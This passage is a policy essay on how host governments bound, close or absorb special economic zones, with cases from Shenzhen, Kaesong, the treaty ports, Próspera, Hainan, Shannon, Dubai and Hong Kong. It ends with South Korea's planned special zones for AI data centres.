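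Other advocates put more weight on competition. Lutter's 2018 essay *Local Governments Are Changing the World* argues that China succeeded because it tested reforms in zones when it could not introduce them nationally. In a reply, the law professor Tom Bell agrees but argues that zones improve government only if they have to compete for workers and capital that can move freely, and that they may do harm if they merely create local privileges. The geographer Sarah Moser doubts that such projects are usually so benign. She objects to founders who accept land from corrupt or undemocratic leaders and then reject the country's laws, and she says that many existing zones are not accountable to any public.

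Attempts to found charter cities have gone badly. Romer discussed the idea with Madagascar's president in December 2008. Protests soon broke out over the president's plan to lease a huge area of farmland to Daewoo, a South Korean company, for 99 years. Guards killed 28 people outside the presidential palace, and the president resigned. Honduras passed a charter-city law in 2011 but never legally created the transparency commission that Romer was supposed to join, and he withdrew in 2012. The Supreme Court ruled against the law a month later. Congress removed the judges who had opposed it and passed a revised version in 2013. Congress repealed that version in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional in 2024.

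The economist Lant Pritchett argues that a charter city needs a host government that can credibly promise to leave it alone, but a government that can keep such a promise can probably reform its own institutions. A government that cannot keep it must bring in a foreign guarantor, which looks like giving up sovereignty. China's government was strong enough to protect Shenzhen's exceptions, and it was also able to reform the villages without a zone.

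## How a zone is kept bounded, and who decides

The Dominican Republic's zones had little effect on local industry because they bought almost nothing from it. No government had to impose that separation. Other zones stay separate because a government enforces it with a fence, an entry permit, a customs post or a law. The cause of the separation affects how long it is likely to last. Weak ties to local industry usually take years to strengthen, since local suppliers have to improve first, but a government can open a zone's border or close the zone in a day.

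### Why a ruler may prefer a zone that stays small

Opening a whole economy pleases investors, but it also destroys the licences, tariffs and monopolies that give protected firms their income. Officials often share in that income, which economists call rent because it comes from privilege rather than production. With a zone, a ruler can bring in wages, fees and foreign currency from new investors and leave the rents elsewhere alone.

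On Rodrik's account, this arrangement got exporting started in Mauritius without a fight. But Moberg (2014), in *The political economy of special economic zones*, warns that officials can use a zone to relieve pressure for wider reforms that would threaten their rents. Investors who might otherwise lobby for better ports or courts, for example, may not do so once they have their own. Allen and Ge (2026), in *Fragmenting Commercial Governance*, assembled data on more than 500 African zones and found that countries with weak institutions tend to build more of them. They call zones an institutional shortcut. The shortcut helps the firms inside, but it may make it seem less urgent to repair the courts that everyone else uses.

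Moberg asks when self-interested officials would run zones that benefit the country. They have to find out which sites and industries will be profitable, and she thinks private developers or local governments are better placed to do so than a ministry. They also have to gain personally from growth. Elections can give them this incentive, and so can a system like China's, where local leaders won promotion for growth and local governments kept part of the tax they raised. Indian officials could earn more by putting obstacles in firms' way than from growth. In a 2005 survey, most firms needed approval from 15 authorities to enter a zone, and over 60 per cent said they frequently made "irregular payments".

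In *Why No Chinese Miracle in Africa?*, Moberg and Vlad Tarko model how a zone might start a chain of reforms. In a simplified example, a governor collects 10 million dollars a year from protected firms and would collect only 8 million in tax if he opened his province, so he keeps it closed. Then a zone opens next door and draws firms away, which cuts his income to 6 million. If he can still expect 8 million in tax from opening the province, he now gains by doing so, and his decision puts pressure on the next province's governor.

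The process stops if the tax goes to the national treasury, because the governor then gains nothing by opening up. It also never starts unless someone in the elite wants the first zone. Moberg and Tarko therefore expect zones to lead to national development only where local governments keep their own revenue and the elite is divided. They contrast China with Ghana. Mauritius fits this rule less well, since its government is centralized and its zone still helped bring about wider reform.

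### When the early winners want reform to stop

Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, compared the countries that had left communism and concluded that the more serious opposition to economic reform came from people who had profited from its first stage. In the early 1990s, most theorists had worried instead about the losers, who they thought would lose their jobs first and vote the reformers out before the benefits arrived.

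Half-finished reform creates price gaps. When a government had freed foreign trade but not domestic prices, the manager of a state enterprise could get oil at the low official price and sell it abroad at the world price. He did not want central planning back, but freeing domestic prices would have ended his profit. Hellman expects people who profit this way to support reform until their income peaks and then block the next step.

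He grouped the countries by how far they had liberalized. The last column uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality.

| Group | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow reformers | 72% | 30% |

The countries that reformed only partway had the largest losses in output and the fastest rises in inequality. Governments also changed hands more often in the countries that reformed furthest, which led Hellman to think that political competition restrains the winners. He says the data cannot prove cause and effect. Many of the advanced reformers also bordered Western Europe, which probably helped them in other ways.

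A zone is also a partial reform, though Hellman was not writing about zones, and its boundary creates price gaps. The officials who imported cars through Hainan in the 1980s could profit only because the mainland still had high tariffs. A firm with a tax holiday has a similar reason to oppose giving one to its competitors. When the economist Hu Angang argued in the mid-1990s that China should end the zones' special treatment, Shenzhen's leaders publicly defended it, much as one would expect from Hellman's argument. But by then zone policies had spread across much of the country, because the central government decided who else could have them and Shenzhen had no veto.

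### Shenzhen's second line

The "first line" separated the Shenzhen zone from Hong Kong, and the "second line" separated it from the rest of China. Construction of the second line began in 1982, and from 1986 it was in full use, with about 85 kilometres of wire fence, guard posts and a small number of road checkpoints. Chinese citizens from elsewhere needed a border pass to cross it, normally from the police in their home district. The government wanted to stop duty-free goods from leaking inland and to limit how many people could get close to Hong Kong.

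People crossed anyway. Some bought forged passes, and others paid guides to take them through holes in the wire. Manufacturers built factories outside the fence, where land was cheaper and workers needed no pass. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics company, put its huge Longhua plant there in the 1990s.

The fence did even less to contain the zone's rules. Contract hiring and other zone policies had spread to many parts of China before the second line was in full use. Beijing was willing to let other places copy Shenzhen's policies, but it still wanted to control who and what entered and left the zone.

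By the 2000s the fence was mostly a nuisance. Commuters queued at the checkpoints, and because the zone's laws applied only inside it, the same offence could bring different penalties in different parts of the city. Police gradually stopped checking passes. The State Council formally abolished the second line only in January 2018, more than seven years after the zone had expanded to cover the whole city.

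### Kaesong

The Kaesong complex, just north of the border between the two Koreas, shipped its first products in December 2004. South Korean firms brought machines, materials and managers, and a power line from the South supplied electricity. North Korea provided the land and the workers. The firms paid wages in dollars to a North Korean agency, which passed on part of the money to the workers in local currency and coupons. The South Korean government put the dollar payments at about $120 million in 2015.

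For Pyongyang this was close to ideal, since it earned foreign currency without changing how it ran any other factory. Buses took the workers in and out, and supervisors limited their contact with the South Koreans. But firms handed out Choco Pies, a chocolate snack, in place of cash bonuses, and workers resold them. The pies turned up in markets far from Kaesong, and the authorities eventually pressed the firms to stop giving them out.

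In April 2013, during a crisis over its third nuclear test, North Korea barred South Koreans from entering the Kaesong Industrial Complex, then withdrew its workers, about 53,000 people employed by 123 firms. The complex stayed shut for five months. To reopen it, the two governments agreed in August to keep it running whatever happened between them.

The agreement lasted two and a half years. On 10 February 2016, after the North tested a nuclear weapon and launched a rocket, South Korea announced it was closing the complex, which by then had 124 firms and about 54,000 workers. The next day the North expelled the remaining South Koreans and seized the firms' equipment and stock, and the South cut off the power. The firms claimed losses of about 815 billion won. The government in Seoul accepted most of that figure but compensated them for only part of it.

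Either government could stop the Kaesong Industrial Complex alone. North Korea withdrew its workers in 2013, and South Korea withdrew its firms and cut off the electricity in 2016. The cost did not deter South Korea, because the complex's 2015 output of about 560 million dollars equalled roughly 0.04 per cent of South Korean GDP. North Korea gave up far more relative to its economy when it stopped work in 2013, which may be why it agreed to reopen the complex.

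With no one else to appeal to, the owners challenged the closure in South Korea's Constitutional Court, which rejected their case in 2022. A panel that reviewed the closure for the Unification Ministry had found in 2017 that President Park Geun-hye ordered it verbally, without following the formal procedure.

### The treaty ports

China's rulers had much less choice about the treaty ports. After Britain won the First Opium War, the 1842 Treaty of Nanking opened five ports to British traders, and later treaties opened dozens more. Foreigners there answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts, and the treaties held China's import tariff to about 5 per cent.

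The Qing government could not close the ports without risking another war, but it could resist the spread of foreign business beyond them. Foreign merchants had no general right to set up business inland. In 1876 merchants opened a short railway from Shanghai to Woosung without permission, and the following year Chinese officials bought it and tore it up.

The geographer Rhoads Murphey argued in *The Treaty Ports and China's Modernization* (1970) that the ports had little influence on China, whereas colonial ports such as Calcutta and Bombay had reshaped India. China already had a large and well-organized commercial economy. Its own merchants kept control of inland trade, and foreign manufacturers sold little that most villagers needed and could not get at home. On this view, the ports' weak ties to the rest of the economy contained them at least as much as official resistance did.

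Ruixue Jia's *The Legacies of Forced Freedom* (2014) found larger and more lasting effects. She compared prefectures that had treaty ports with similar ones on the coast or the Yangtze, and the treaty-port prefectures grew faster over the long run. The Communist government cut most of them off from foreign trade after 1949, but when China reopened, the former treaty ports again grew faster.

Jia's result does not refute Murphey, who asked whether the ports changed China. She shows that they changed the places around them, and comparing places cannot answer his question. Some of the former ports' growth in her later period may also have come from new privileges instead of old advantages, because at least eight of the 14 coastal cities that received zone policies in 1984 had been treaty ports, as had Xiamen and Shantou. Shantou then grew no faster than the rest of Guangdong, so having been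 a treaty port did not guarantee faster growth.

Murphey's verdict is weakest on politics, because a boundary that kept out the host's police could shelter people who meant to overthrow the host's government. The Chinese Communist Party held its first congress in 1921 in Shanghai's French Concession, where the Chinese police had no authority. French police disrupted the meeting, but the delegates got away and finished it on a boat outside the city.

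Foreign privileges in the ports ended only when the foreign powers gave them up. Britain and the United States renounced theirs in 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan.

### Próspera

Honduras has found it easier to repeal a zone's law than to remove the zone. In 2022 Congress repealed the 2013 law under which Próspera, a privately run charter city on the island of Roatán, was set up. Its chief executive, Erick Brimen, says it had about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs at its height, according to La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*. Firms still operate there without the legal terms that attracted them, and Brimen says the loss of those terms has kept new firms away. la diaria's *Próspera* quotes Fernando García Rodríguez, the previous government's commissioner against such zones, who calls Próspera an attempt to build a state within a state.

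Próspera has also kept appointing officials. Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the zone swore in a civil prosecutor to enforce its rules and collect its taxes. On 21 September the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint accusing him and another man linked to the zone of treason and usurpation of public functions. The company, which is not a party to the complaint, proposed talks the next day. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the company promised to attract more than a billion dollars of investment if the government let it operate.

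Dagoberto Aspra, the state's chief lawyer, says he is open to conciliation but has to enforce the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling. According to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, the judges unanimously found the zone law unconstitutional but split eight to seven on whether it was void from the start. The narrow vote matters because Próspera had invested while the law was in force.

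The free-trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic lets the company bring a claim against Honduras outside the Honduran courts. In December 2022 the company announced a claim for up to 10.775 billion dollars, as El Periódico Honduras' *ZEDE Prospera presenta demanda millonaria contra el Estado de Honduras* (2022) reported. It used the agreement to file the claim with ICSID, the World Bank body that handles disputes between investors and states. Brimen argues that the zone law promised a transition of at least ten years, and that Honduras's treaties protect existing investments for 50.

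Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer, replies that the Supreme Court may make its rulings retroactive and that nobody has expropriated Próspera's property. He accepts that the company has grounds to go to an international tribunal, but says it will have to prove what it lost.

Honduras tried to leave this system by withdrawing from ICSID in August 2024, but pending cases continued and new ones followed. Under President Nasry Asfura it was due to rejoin on 16 August 2026, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026). Próspera has cut its claim to about $1.63 billion, and Javier Briceño, an arbitration lawyer, expects a ruling in 2028. He may not be neutral. *Próspera Under Attack*, published in Stone Cold Truth, a partisan American newsletter that supports the zone, says he delivered a law firm's letter inviting the government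 to settle.

Even the smaller claim equals about 466,000 dollars for each job Próspera had at its peak, and roughly 4 per cent of Honduras's annual output. La diaria puts the project's initial capital at around 120 million dollars, less than a thirteenth of what Próspera now seeks.

Honduras may still defeat Próspera's claim. On 30 September 2026 a tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction over a separate claim for 460 million dollars by JLL Capital, a Mexican firm. Infobae's *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en arbitraje internacional* (2026) quotes Aspra calling the ruling the country's first victory among 13 such cases. The tribunal based its decision on an exclusion for financial services in a different treaty, so the ruling is weak evidence about Próspera's chances.

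A victory for Próspera would not bring the zone's law back either, because the trade agreement limits a final award to money or the return of property. The threat of having to pay may still persuade Honduras to offer a settlement. Briceño says the company is mainly asking to keep operating with its rights intact. Asfura's party passed the original law, and Stone Cold Truth complains that his government is squandering the goodwill it had in Washington, but the state's lawyers have so far continued to fight the case.

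### Hainan's two lines

China's newest large zone boundary surrounds Hainan, an island of about 10 million people. On 18 December 2025 China began to run the whole island as a special customs area, with a "first line" of customs control facing the rest of the world and a "second line" facing the mainland. About 74 per cent of tariff categories can now enter Hainan duty-free, up from 21 per cent. Customs officers check goods leaving for the mainland at ten designated ports and airports, where the mainland's duties normally apply.

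Goods processed in Hainan are an important exception. If an eligible Hainan firm imports materials worth 100 yuan and adds at least 30 yuan of value, it can sell the product on the mainland without paying import duty. The government hopes this will bring factories to the island and not just importers looking for a cheap way into China.

Shenzhen's second line controlled both people and goods, but Hainan's leaves Chinese travellers free to come and go. The sea also makes Hainan's line easier to guard than a wire fence through a growing city. Some goods will still leak out. Chinese customs has repeatedly broken up rings that pay tourists to buy duty-free goods on the island, which the rings then resell on the mainland.

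Hainan will be a useful test of Hellman's argument. Factories that move there for the processing rule will benefit from it only while the mainland keeps its tariffs, so they will have a reason to oppose tariff cuts. It is too early to tell whether they will have enough influence to matter, since the new customs regime has been running for less than a year.

### What a host needs in order to close an enclave

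A host can shut an enclave on its own if it controls something the enclave needs and cannot get elsewhere. Kaesong depended in this way on both electricity and labour, and an AI-run enclave would probably depend in the same way on electricity. Withdrawing an enclave's legal status is less effective. Honduras discouraged new investors in Próspera by repealing its zone law, but firms already there could stay and operate under ordinary law.

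People in the host may be able to hurt an enclave even without the power to close it. In 1925 and 1926 Chinese workers in Hong Kong and in the foreign concession at Canton went on strike for more than a year, and a boycott sharply reduced British trade. Hong Kong survived because Britain supported it and other workers eventually replaced the strikers.

To close an enclave, the host must also be willing to lose the wages, taxes and orders it provided, and to risk penalties from outside. The strength of the outside protector accounts for much of the difference between the cases. Foreign navies made closing the treaty ports almost unthinkable for a century. A trade agreement has put a price on closing Próspera, but Honduras may decide to pay it. The firms at Kaesong had no protector apart from the two governments that ran the complex, and both were prepared to give it up.

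These conditions can change as a zone grows. When Deng described Shenzhen in 1985 as an experiment that might fail, China could still have closed it without much harm to the national economy. Millions of migrants now live in the city, and Guangdong depends on it for much of its revenue. The purchases, wages and taxes that make a zone useful to its host also make it harder to close, so a government that wants to remain able to close a zone has to accept a less useful one.

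## How a host catches up and a zone loses its privileges

Few governments shut a thriving zone. More often the zone stays open while its differences from the rest of the country shrink, until its special status means very little. This is absorption, and a host can reach it in three ways. It can adopt the zone's rules everywhere, as Poland did with its zones' tax terms in 2018. It can withdraw the privileges, so that zone firms have to follow the ordinary rules. Or it can leave both sets of rules alone and grow faster than the zone.

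When a host adopts its zone's rules, it completes an institutional transformation, provided the zone helped persuade the government. Withdrawing the zone's privileges changes only the zone. Faster growth in the rest of the country may have nothing to do with the zone. If a country strikes oil, for example, its zone's share of output will shrink even if nobody outside has learned anything from the zone.

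Governments often extend part of a zone's advantage to all firms and withdraw the rest, and with tax rates the two shares can be measured. Suppose ordinary firms pay 30 per cent and zone firms 10, and the government then charges everyone 15. The ordinary rate has fallen 15 points and the zone rate has risen 5, closing the 20-point gap, so three quarters of the convergence is adoption of the zone's terms and one quarter is withdrawal of its privileges.

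A privilege can also lose value without any change in the zone's law. Yusuf reports that the average tariff worldwide fell from 15 per cent in 1990 to 5.2 per cent in 2017. At those rates, a zone factory that imports 80 dollars' worth of parts for each radio would have saved 12 dollars in duty per radio in 1990 and about 4 dollars in 2017. He concludes that most middle- and high-income countries no longer have a good reason for zones. Duty-free imports are still worth more in low-income countries, where tariffs averaged 11 per cent.

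### China's single tax rate

According to Cheng, the zones' privileges became common across China after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. By 2007, the zones also made up too much of the economy for their terms to be very special. Zeng's estimate, cited in the foreign investment magazine fDi Intelligence, is that the main zones produced about 22 per cent of China's GDP that year and received 46 per cent of its foreign direct investment.

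The tax advantage lasted longer than most of the others. Before 2008 the standard tax on profits was 33 per cent, including local tax, while many foreign firms in designated areas paid 15 to 24 per cent, according to The Tax Adviser, an American accounting magazine. Domestic firms had reason to complain, and Yusuf notes that some mainland money went to Hong Kong and came back as "foreign" investment to get the better terms.

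The National People's Congress' *Enterprise Income Tax Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007) ended most of this on 1 January 2008.

| Type of firm | Tax on profits before 2008 | Tax on profits under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domestic firm | 33% | 25% |
| Foreign firm in a designated area | 15–24% | 25%, after a transition |
| High-technology firm with state support | 15% in approved zones | 15% anywhere |

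A zone firm at the lowest rate had paid 1.5 million yuan in tax on a profit of 10 million, while an ordinary firm had paid 3.3 million. Under the new rate both would pay 2.5 million. The ordinary rate fell 8 percentage points and the zone rate rose 10, so the reform closed the gap slightly more by withdrawing the zones' privilege than by extending it to other firms.

The State Council gave firms already on low rates five years to reach the standard rate, according to China Law & Practice's *Circular on the Implementation of Transitional Preferential Enterprise Income Tax Policies* (2008). The 15 per cent rate rose in annual steps and reached 25 per cent in 2012. The zones also kept a small concession. According to China Law Insight's *Transitional tax incentive policies relating to the enterprise income tax* (2008), new high-technology firms in the special economic zones and Pudong would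 pay no income tax for two years after their first income there, and half the standard rate for the next three.

A host that ends one zone's privileges can grant them again elsewhere. The government has since brought back the 15 per cent rate for chosen industries in a few places, including Qianhai (part of Shenzhen) in 2014 and Hainan in 2020.

Losing the tax advantage did not obviously harm Shenzhen. Its share of Guangdong's output kept rising after 2010, though it might have risen further at the lower tax rate. According to fDi Intelligence, the older zones still had skilled workers, commercial networks and good locations, which inland provinces could not acquire by changing tax law.

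### Extending the Shenzhen zone

China extended the Shenzhen zone to the whole city on 1 July 2010 and, according to Cheng, enlarged Xiamen's zone twelvefold on the same day. The main effect in Shenzhen was legal, because the city could now apply the special laws it made for the zone to the outlying districts of Bao'an and Longgang. It could also put more money into their roads and services. The extension did little for firms' tax bills, since the tax gap was already closing.

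Those districts had fallen well behind. Cheng describes a migrant worker who earned 3,000 yuan a month in Futian, inside the old zone, and spent three hours a day on buses because he could only afford to live in Bao'an. The extension was adoption on a small scale, limited to Bao'an and Longgang, and it changed nothing for the rest of China.

By then the central government was giving special status to other places for other reasons. Binhai, in Tianjin, was to test financial reforms, and an area around Chongqing and Chengdu was to develop its cities and countryside together. Special status increasingly meant permission to experiment, as it had in the 1980s when Shenzhen tried land auctions and labour contracts.

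### Shannon

Shannon airport, in the west of Ireland, depended on transatlantic aircraft stopping to refuel. By 1958 jets were about to make the stop unnecessary, and 1,800 jobs were at risk in a region with almost no manufacturing. In a talk published by UNIDO, a speaker from Shannon's development company said the government built a runway for jets, set up the company to find new business for the airport, and offered 25 years without tax on export profits. The speaker acknowledged that the zone, which opened in 1959, began as a way to save the airport, not as a plan for industry.

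Dorney's *From Shannon to China* says that Brendan O'Regan, who ran the company, took the idea from reports of a free zone in Panama. Progress was uneven. Sony stayed only a few years, and the zone, which had been used to gaining 500 jobs a year, lost 500 in one recession year. But it eventually created more than 10,000 jobs and a new town. A history of Shannon on 1619 Education, a teaching website, adds that the planners built a second estate next door, at Smithstown, mainly for Irish firms that supplied the larger firms.

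Shannon's advisers worked on zones in Taiwan, Malaysia, Egypt and Sri Lanka, and in 1980 a Chinese delegation took a three-week course at Shannon. One of its members was Jiang Zemin, who later became China's president. Accounts disagree about his rank at the time. The 1619 Education history describes him as a junior customs official, while Arthur (2017), *A tiny Irish town and China's rise to superpower status*, describes him as a senior vice minister. Dorney repeats a story that Jiang promised to build a hundred such zones in China, but presents it as hearsay.

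Shannon probably had more influence on how Chinese officials ran their zones than on whether they had any. China's leaders had approved the zones in principle in July 1979, and Shenzhen had signed its first housing deal with a Hong Kong investor on 1 January 1980, before the delegation visited Shannon. The delegation had also toured several other countries before it reached Ireland, as China Daily reports. China Services Info's *How Ireland's free trade zone model inspired the Shenzhen SEZ* gives Shannon too much credit when it says that China opened its four zones after the visit and based them on Shannon. Callanan, a Shannon planner who met the visitors, thought they were exploring and did not yet know if the idea would work.

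Barry (2011), in *Foreign Investment and the Politics of Export Profits Tax Relief 1956*, shows that Ireland's low tax on companies began as a national policy and did not spread from Shannon. In October 1956 the prime minister, John Costello, announced that manufacturers would pay only half the usual income tax on profits from additional exports. He overruled the finance ministry and the tax authorities, who had resisted the idea since 1945. The next government raised the relief to 100 per cent. By 1960 the relief covered all exports of goods made in Ireland, according to Walsh and Sanger in *The historical development and international context of the Irish corporate tax system*. Shannon offered the same kind of relief but guaranteed it for longer than the rest of the country did.

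The relief broke European rules, so from 1981 Ireland replaced it with a 10 per cent tax on manufacturing profits. Firms that already had the relief kept it until 1990. Other companies paid as much as 50 per cent in the 1980s, so firms had a strong reason to be classed as manufacturers, and one went to court over whether ripening bananas counted as manufacturing. Shannon kept an advantage because some service firms there could also get the 10 per cent rate, as Mondaq's *Tax structures in Ireland* explains.

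In 1998 the 10 per cent rate also came into conflict with European rules. Ireland settled on 12.5 per cent for all trading profits from 2003 and let existing manufacturers keep their 10 per cent until 2010. The ordinary rate had been 32 per cent in 1998, 22 points above the special rate, and it fell by 19.5 points. By this measure, Ireland's move towards the lower rate made up nearly nine tenths of the convergence, compared with less than half for China's. But Ireland was extending its own export policy, under pressure from the European Union. Shannon lost its tax advantage without having caused the change, so on tax at least, Ireland absorbed the zone without being much transformed by it.

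China and Ireland gave existing firms years of notice, which made it hard for those firms to argue that the state had broken its promises. Honduras did not agree on a transition like this with Próspera and is now fighting the company's claim.

### Dubai

Dubai, one of the United Arab Emirates, opened the Jebel Ali Free Zone beside its new port in 1985. The zone's main attraction was that a foreign investor could own all of a company there. Outside the free zones, foreign investors generally needed an Emirati partner who held at least 51 per cent. Zone firms also got long guarantees of zero tax, but these were worth less than they sounded because few firms outside the zones paid tax on their profits either.

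In 2021 the federal government let foreigners own 100 per cent of companies outside the zones in most lines of business, which closed most of the ownership gap. By then the zones had shown for 35 years that foreign firms would come if they could keep control. The pandemic and competition from Saudi Arabia probably affected the timing.

In 2023 the United Arab Emirates introduced a 9 per cent tax on profits above 375,000 dirhams, about 100,000 dollars. Zone firms can still pay nothing on qualifying income, such as income from many kinds of manufacturing, so the new tax gave some of them an advantage over firms outside that had hardly existed before. But a zone consultancy that mainly serves clients in the city pays 9 per cent, like its competitors outside. Since 2025 Dubai has also let zone companies apply for permits to do business in the rest of the emirate, and they pay the 9 per cent tax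 on what they earn there.

The Dubai International Financial Centre, a zone for banks and other financial firms, still has its own commercial courts, which work in English under common law. Since 2011, firms with no connection to the zone have been able to choose these courts in their contracts. Firms in the rest of Dubai can therefore use the courts without Dubai having to set up similar ones outside the zone.

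### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country where they operate. If a group pays less than that in one country, another country may collect the difference. IFSC.ie's *IFSC Tax Incentives* notes that Ireland signed up but kept its 12.5 per cent rate for smaller firms.

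To work out the extra tax, officials add up a group's profits and taxes in a country, inside and outside any zones. They then subtract an allowance for real activity from the profits. From 2033 the allowance will be 5 per cent of payroll plus 5 per cent of the value of tangible assets such as buildings and machinery, and until then it is somewhat higher. The group owes the remaining profit multiplied by the gap between 15 per cent and the tax rate it paid.

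Suppose a group's only business in a country is a zone factory that makes 100 million dollars of profit and pays no tax. Its payroll is 40 million and its buildings and machines are worth 160 million. At the 2033 rates the allowance is 10 million, so the group owes 15 per cent of 90 million, or 13.5 million. The tax holiday saves it just 1.5 million compared with an ordinary 15 per cent tax. If the host does not collect the 13.5 million, the parent company's home country may.

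T. K. Whitaker, the top official in Ireland's Department of Finance, made a similar objection to Shannon in 1958. According to Barry, he could not see how an American or British firm would benefit, because under Ireland's tax treaties it would owe more tax at home. The tax Ireland gave up would go to a foreign treasury instead.

Many hosts now collect the extra tax themselves. Ireland has done so since 2024 and the United Arab Emirates since 2025, including in its free zones. The largest groups have lost most of the benefit of the zones' zero rate.

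The rules in 2026 are looser than those in the original agreement. In January the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from the extra taxes that foreign governments charge on profits earned in third countries. The exemption does not cover a host's own top-up tax, so an American group in Dubai still pays it. In a country without a top-up tax, the same group might keep part of its tax holiday, although American tax on foreign profits would still apply. The January agreement also allows more incentives tied to what a firm spends or produces, within limits based on its payroll and equipment. Hosts therefore have a reason to replace tax holidays with credits for wages or machinery.

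Smaller firms can still benefit fully from a zone's low tax rate. If Farole is right that tax incentives had no measurable effect on how well zones did, losing them may matter less than zone managers fear.

### Hong Kong

Since 1997, Hong Kong has been Chinese territory with its own taxes, currency, customs and courts. Although China did not create it as a zone, it shows how a host can outgrow an enclave whose rules stay different. The mainland's GDP figures exclude Hong Kong, so Hong Kong's "share" of mainland GDP is a ratio between two separate economies.

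Hong Kong's GDP was 18.4 per cent of the mainland's in 1997, according to Wikipedia's *Economy of Hong Kong*. By 2017 the share had fallen below 3 per cent, according to *Hong Kong growth stable in past 20 years* (Chen, 2017). It was 2.1 per cent in 2021 and about 2.2 per cent in 2025, if Hong Kong's GDP in 2025 was roughly 3.3 trillion Hong Kong dollars.

Hong Kong's GDP more than doubled between 1997 and 2021, from 1.37 trillion Hong Kong dollars to 2.89 trillion, according to Asia Property Awards' *Hong Kong's economy recovers ahead of its 25th year*. These figures and the ratios imply that the mainland's GDP grew more than eighteenfold over the same period, measured in Hong Kong dollars. To keep pace, Hong Kong would have needed a GDP of about 25 trillion in 2021, nearly nine times what it had. If it had not grown at all, the ratio would have fallen to 1 per cent instead of 2.1.

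The decline has stopped for now, partly because the yuan has weakened since 2021. AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Hong Kong, China 2026* (2026), from a regional economic research office, puts Hong Kong's growth in 2025 at 3.6 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent on the mainland. With that gap, the ratio would take about 50 years to halve, whereas it halved roughly every eight years between 1997 and 2021.

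Mainland China has not caught up with Hong Kong in income. Hong Kong's output per head was about 35 times the mainland's in 1997 and is still about four times as high.

Hong Kong helped change the mainland. Its firms moved their factories to Shenzhen, and Shenzhen used its land auctions as a model. But the falling ratio isn't evidence of this, because it would have fallen just as far if the mainland had grown for unrelated reasons.

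### What the host has to be able to copy

In all these cases, the host could learn or copy much of what made the enclave productive. A legislature can copy a tax rate in one session if the treasury can afford it. Skills take longer, but a foreman could leave a factory in Shenzhen and help run one inland. Suppliers around Masan and Kaohsiung learned to meet the zones' standards. Mauritius could bring its exporters and other firms under similar rules partly because local owners already knew how to export.

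The gap stays open where people outside cannot do this. Dominican manufacturers had zones nearby for decades and still could not supply them. The gap also stays open where the government prefers to keep it. Beijing limits the movement of money in and out of the mainland, so Hong Kong is still useful as a financial bridge to the rest of the world. AMRO regards that role as an important source of Hong Kong's resilience.

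The host's productivity gap also depends on how fast the enclave improves. Suppose firms outside are ten years behind the enclave's firms. If the enclave's productivity rises by 3 per cent a year, the firms outside are about 26 per cent less productive. If it rises by 20 per cent a year, they are 84 per cent less productive, even though they learn just as quickly. Hong Kong was growing by only about 3 per cent a year while the mainland gained on it, which made it fairly easy to catch up with.

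## Zones for AI: what governments have set up and what scenarios describe

A government can use a zone to promote AI in three ways. It can speed up the building of data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on, as South Korea and the United Kingdom are doing. It can let machines work without a person beside them, and Japan has chosen a farming region for driverless tractors. It can also let AI systems decide what the zone makes and where the profits go, which would make it an AI-run enclave, but so far such enclaves exist only in scenarios.

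### Faster data centres

On 29 June 2026 South Korea's government announced three "megaprojects" for the regions outside Seoul. They cover semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI" (AI that controls machines such as robots), according to *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* on the government's website. 박 (2026) reports in *정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차* that the first target for data centres is 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029. That is about the output of eight nuclear reactors.

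In August the president's chief of staff promised a law to create special zones for these projects before the end of the year. The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* (2026) reports that the law would simplify permits and environmental assessments, and help the government supply electricity, water, transport and housing quickly. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the country's two big chipmakers, had already pledged 800 trillion won (about $565 billion) for a cluster of chip factories around the south-western city of Gwangju.

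President Lee Jae Myung wants the projects to spread growth across the country. The Philippine government had a similar aim at Bataan, where the infrastructure cost more than the zone was worth. South Korea at least already has investors for its projects. They might otherwise have built some of the same facilities near Seoul, but moving investment away from the capital is part of the purpose.

The ruling Democratic Party introduced the bill on 20 October. It would create "mega-regional strategic industrial special zones", as The Korea Herald's *Tax credits for strategic product manufacturers, legal framework for mega-regional industrial zones* (2026) translates the name. *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다* (김, 2026) describes how the zones would work. Local governments and companies would draw up a plan and choose from about 320 regulatory exemptions, more than any single Korean law has offered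 before. They could also ask the government to temporarily suspend other rules. Two committees would review the plan, the prime minister would approve it and the industry minister would designate the zone. The government hopes to have at least one zone in each region by the middle of 2027.

It is hard to tell from the 320 exemptions how different the zones would be. Officials could not tell reporters how many were new, and one said the bill contained every exemption the ministries could give. South Korea also already has many zones. In *초광역특구법의 실체는 기업·소수 독점 특혜*, the climate activist 김 reports a count by Jeong Rok, who campaigns against the bill, of 1,281 zones of 67 types. Jeong says that only 15 of the country's 226 local governments have never had one. China's later zones brought smaller benefits than its early ones, perhaps because investors already had so many to choose from, and the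 same could happen in South Korea.

Most of the argument over the bill has been about labour. Unions object to its looser limits on working hours (Jung, 2026, *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*). The party therefore put forward two versions. Only one exempts highly paid professionals and research staff from the 52-hour weekly limit (라, 2026, *김민석 "초광역특구법, 최우선 입법과제 추진"*). Another proposal would let firms keep workers on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two.

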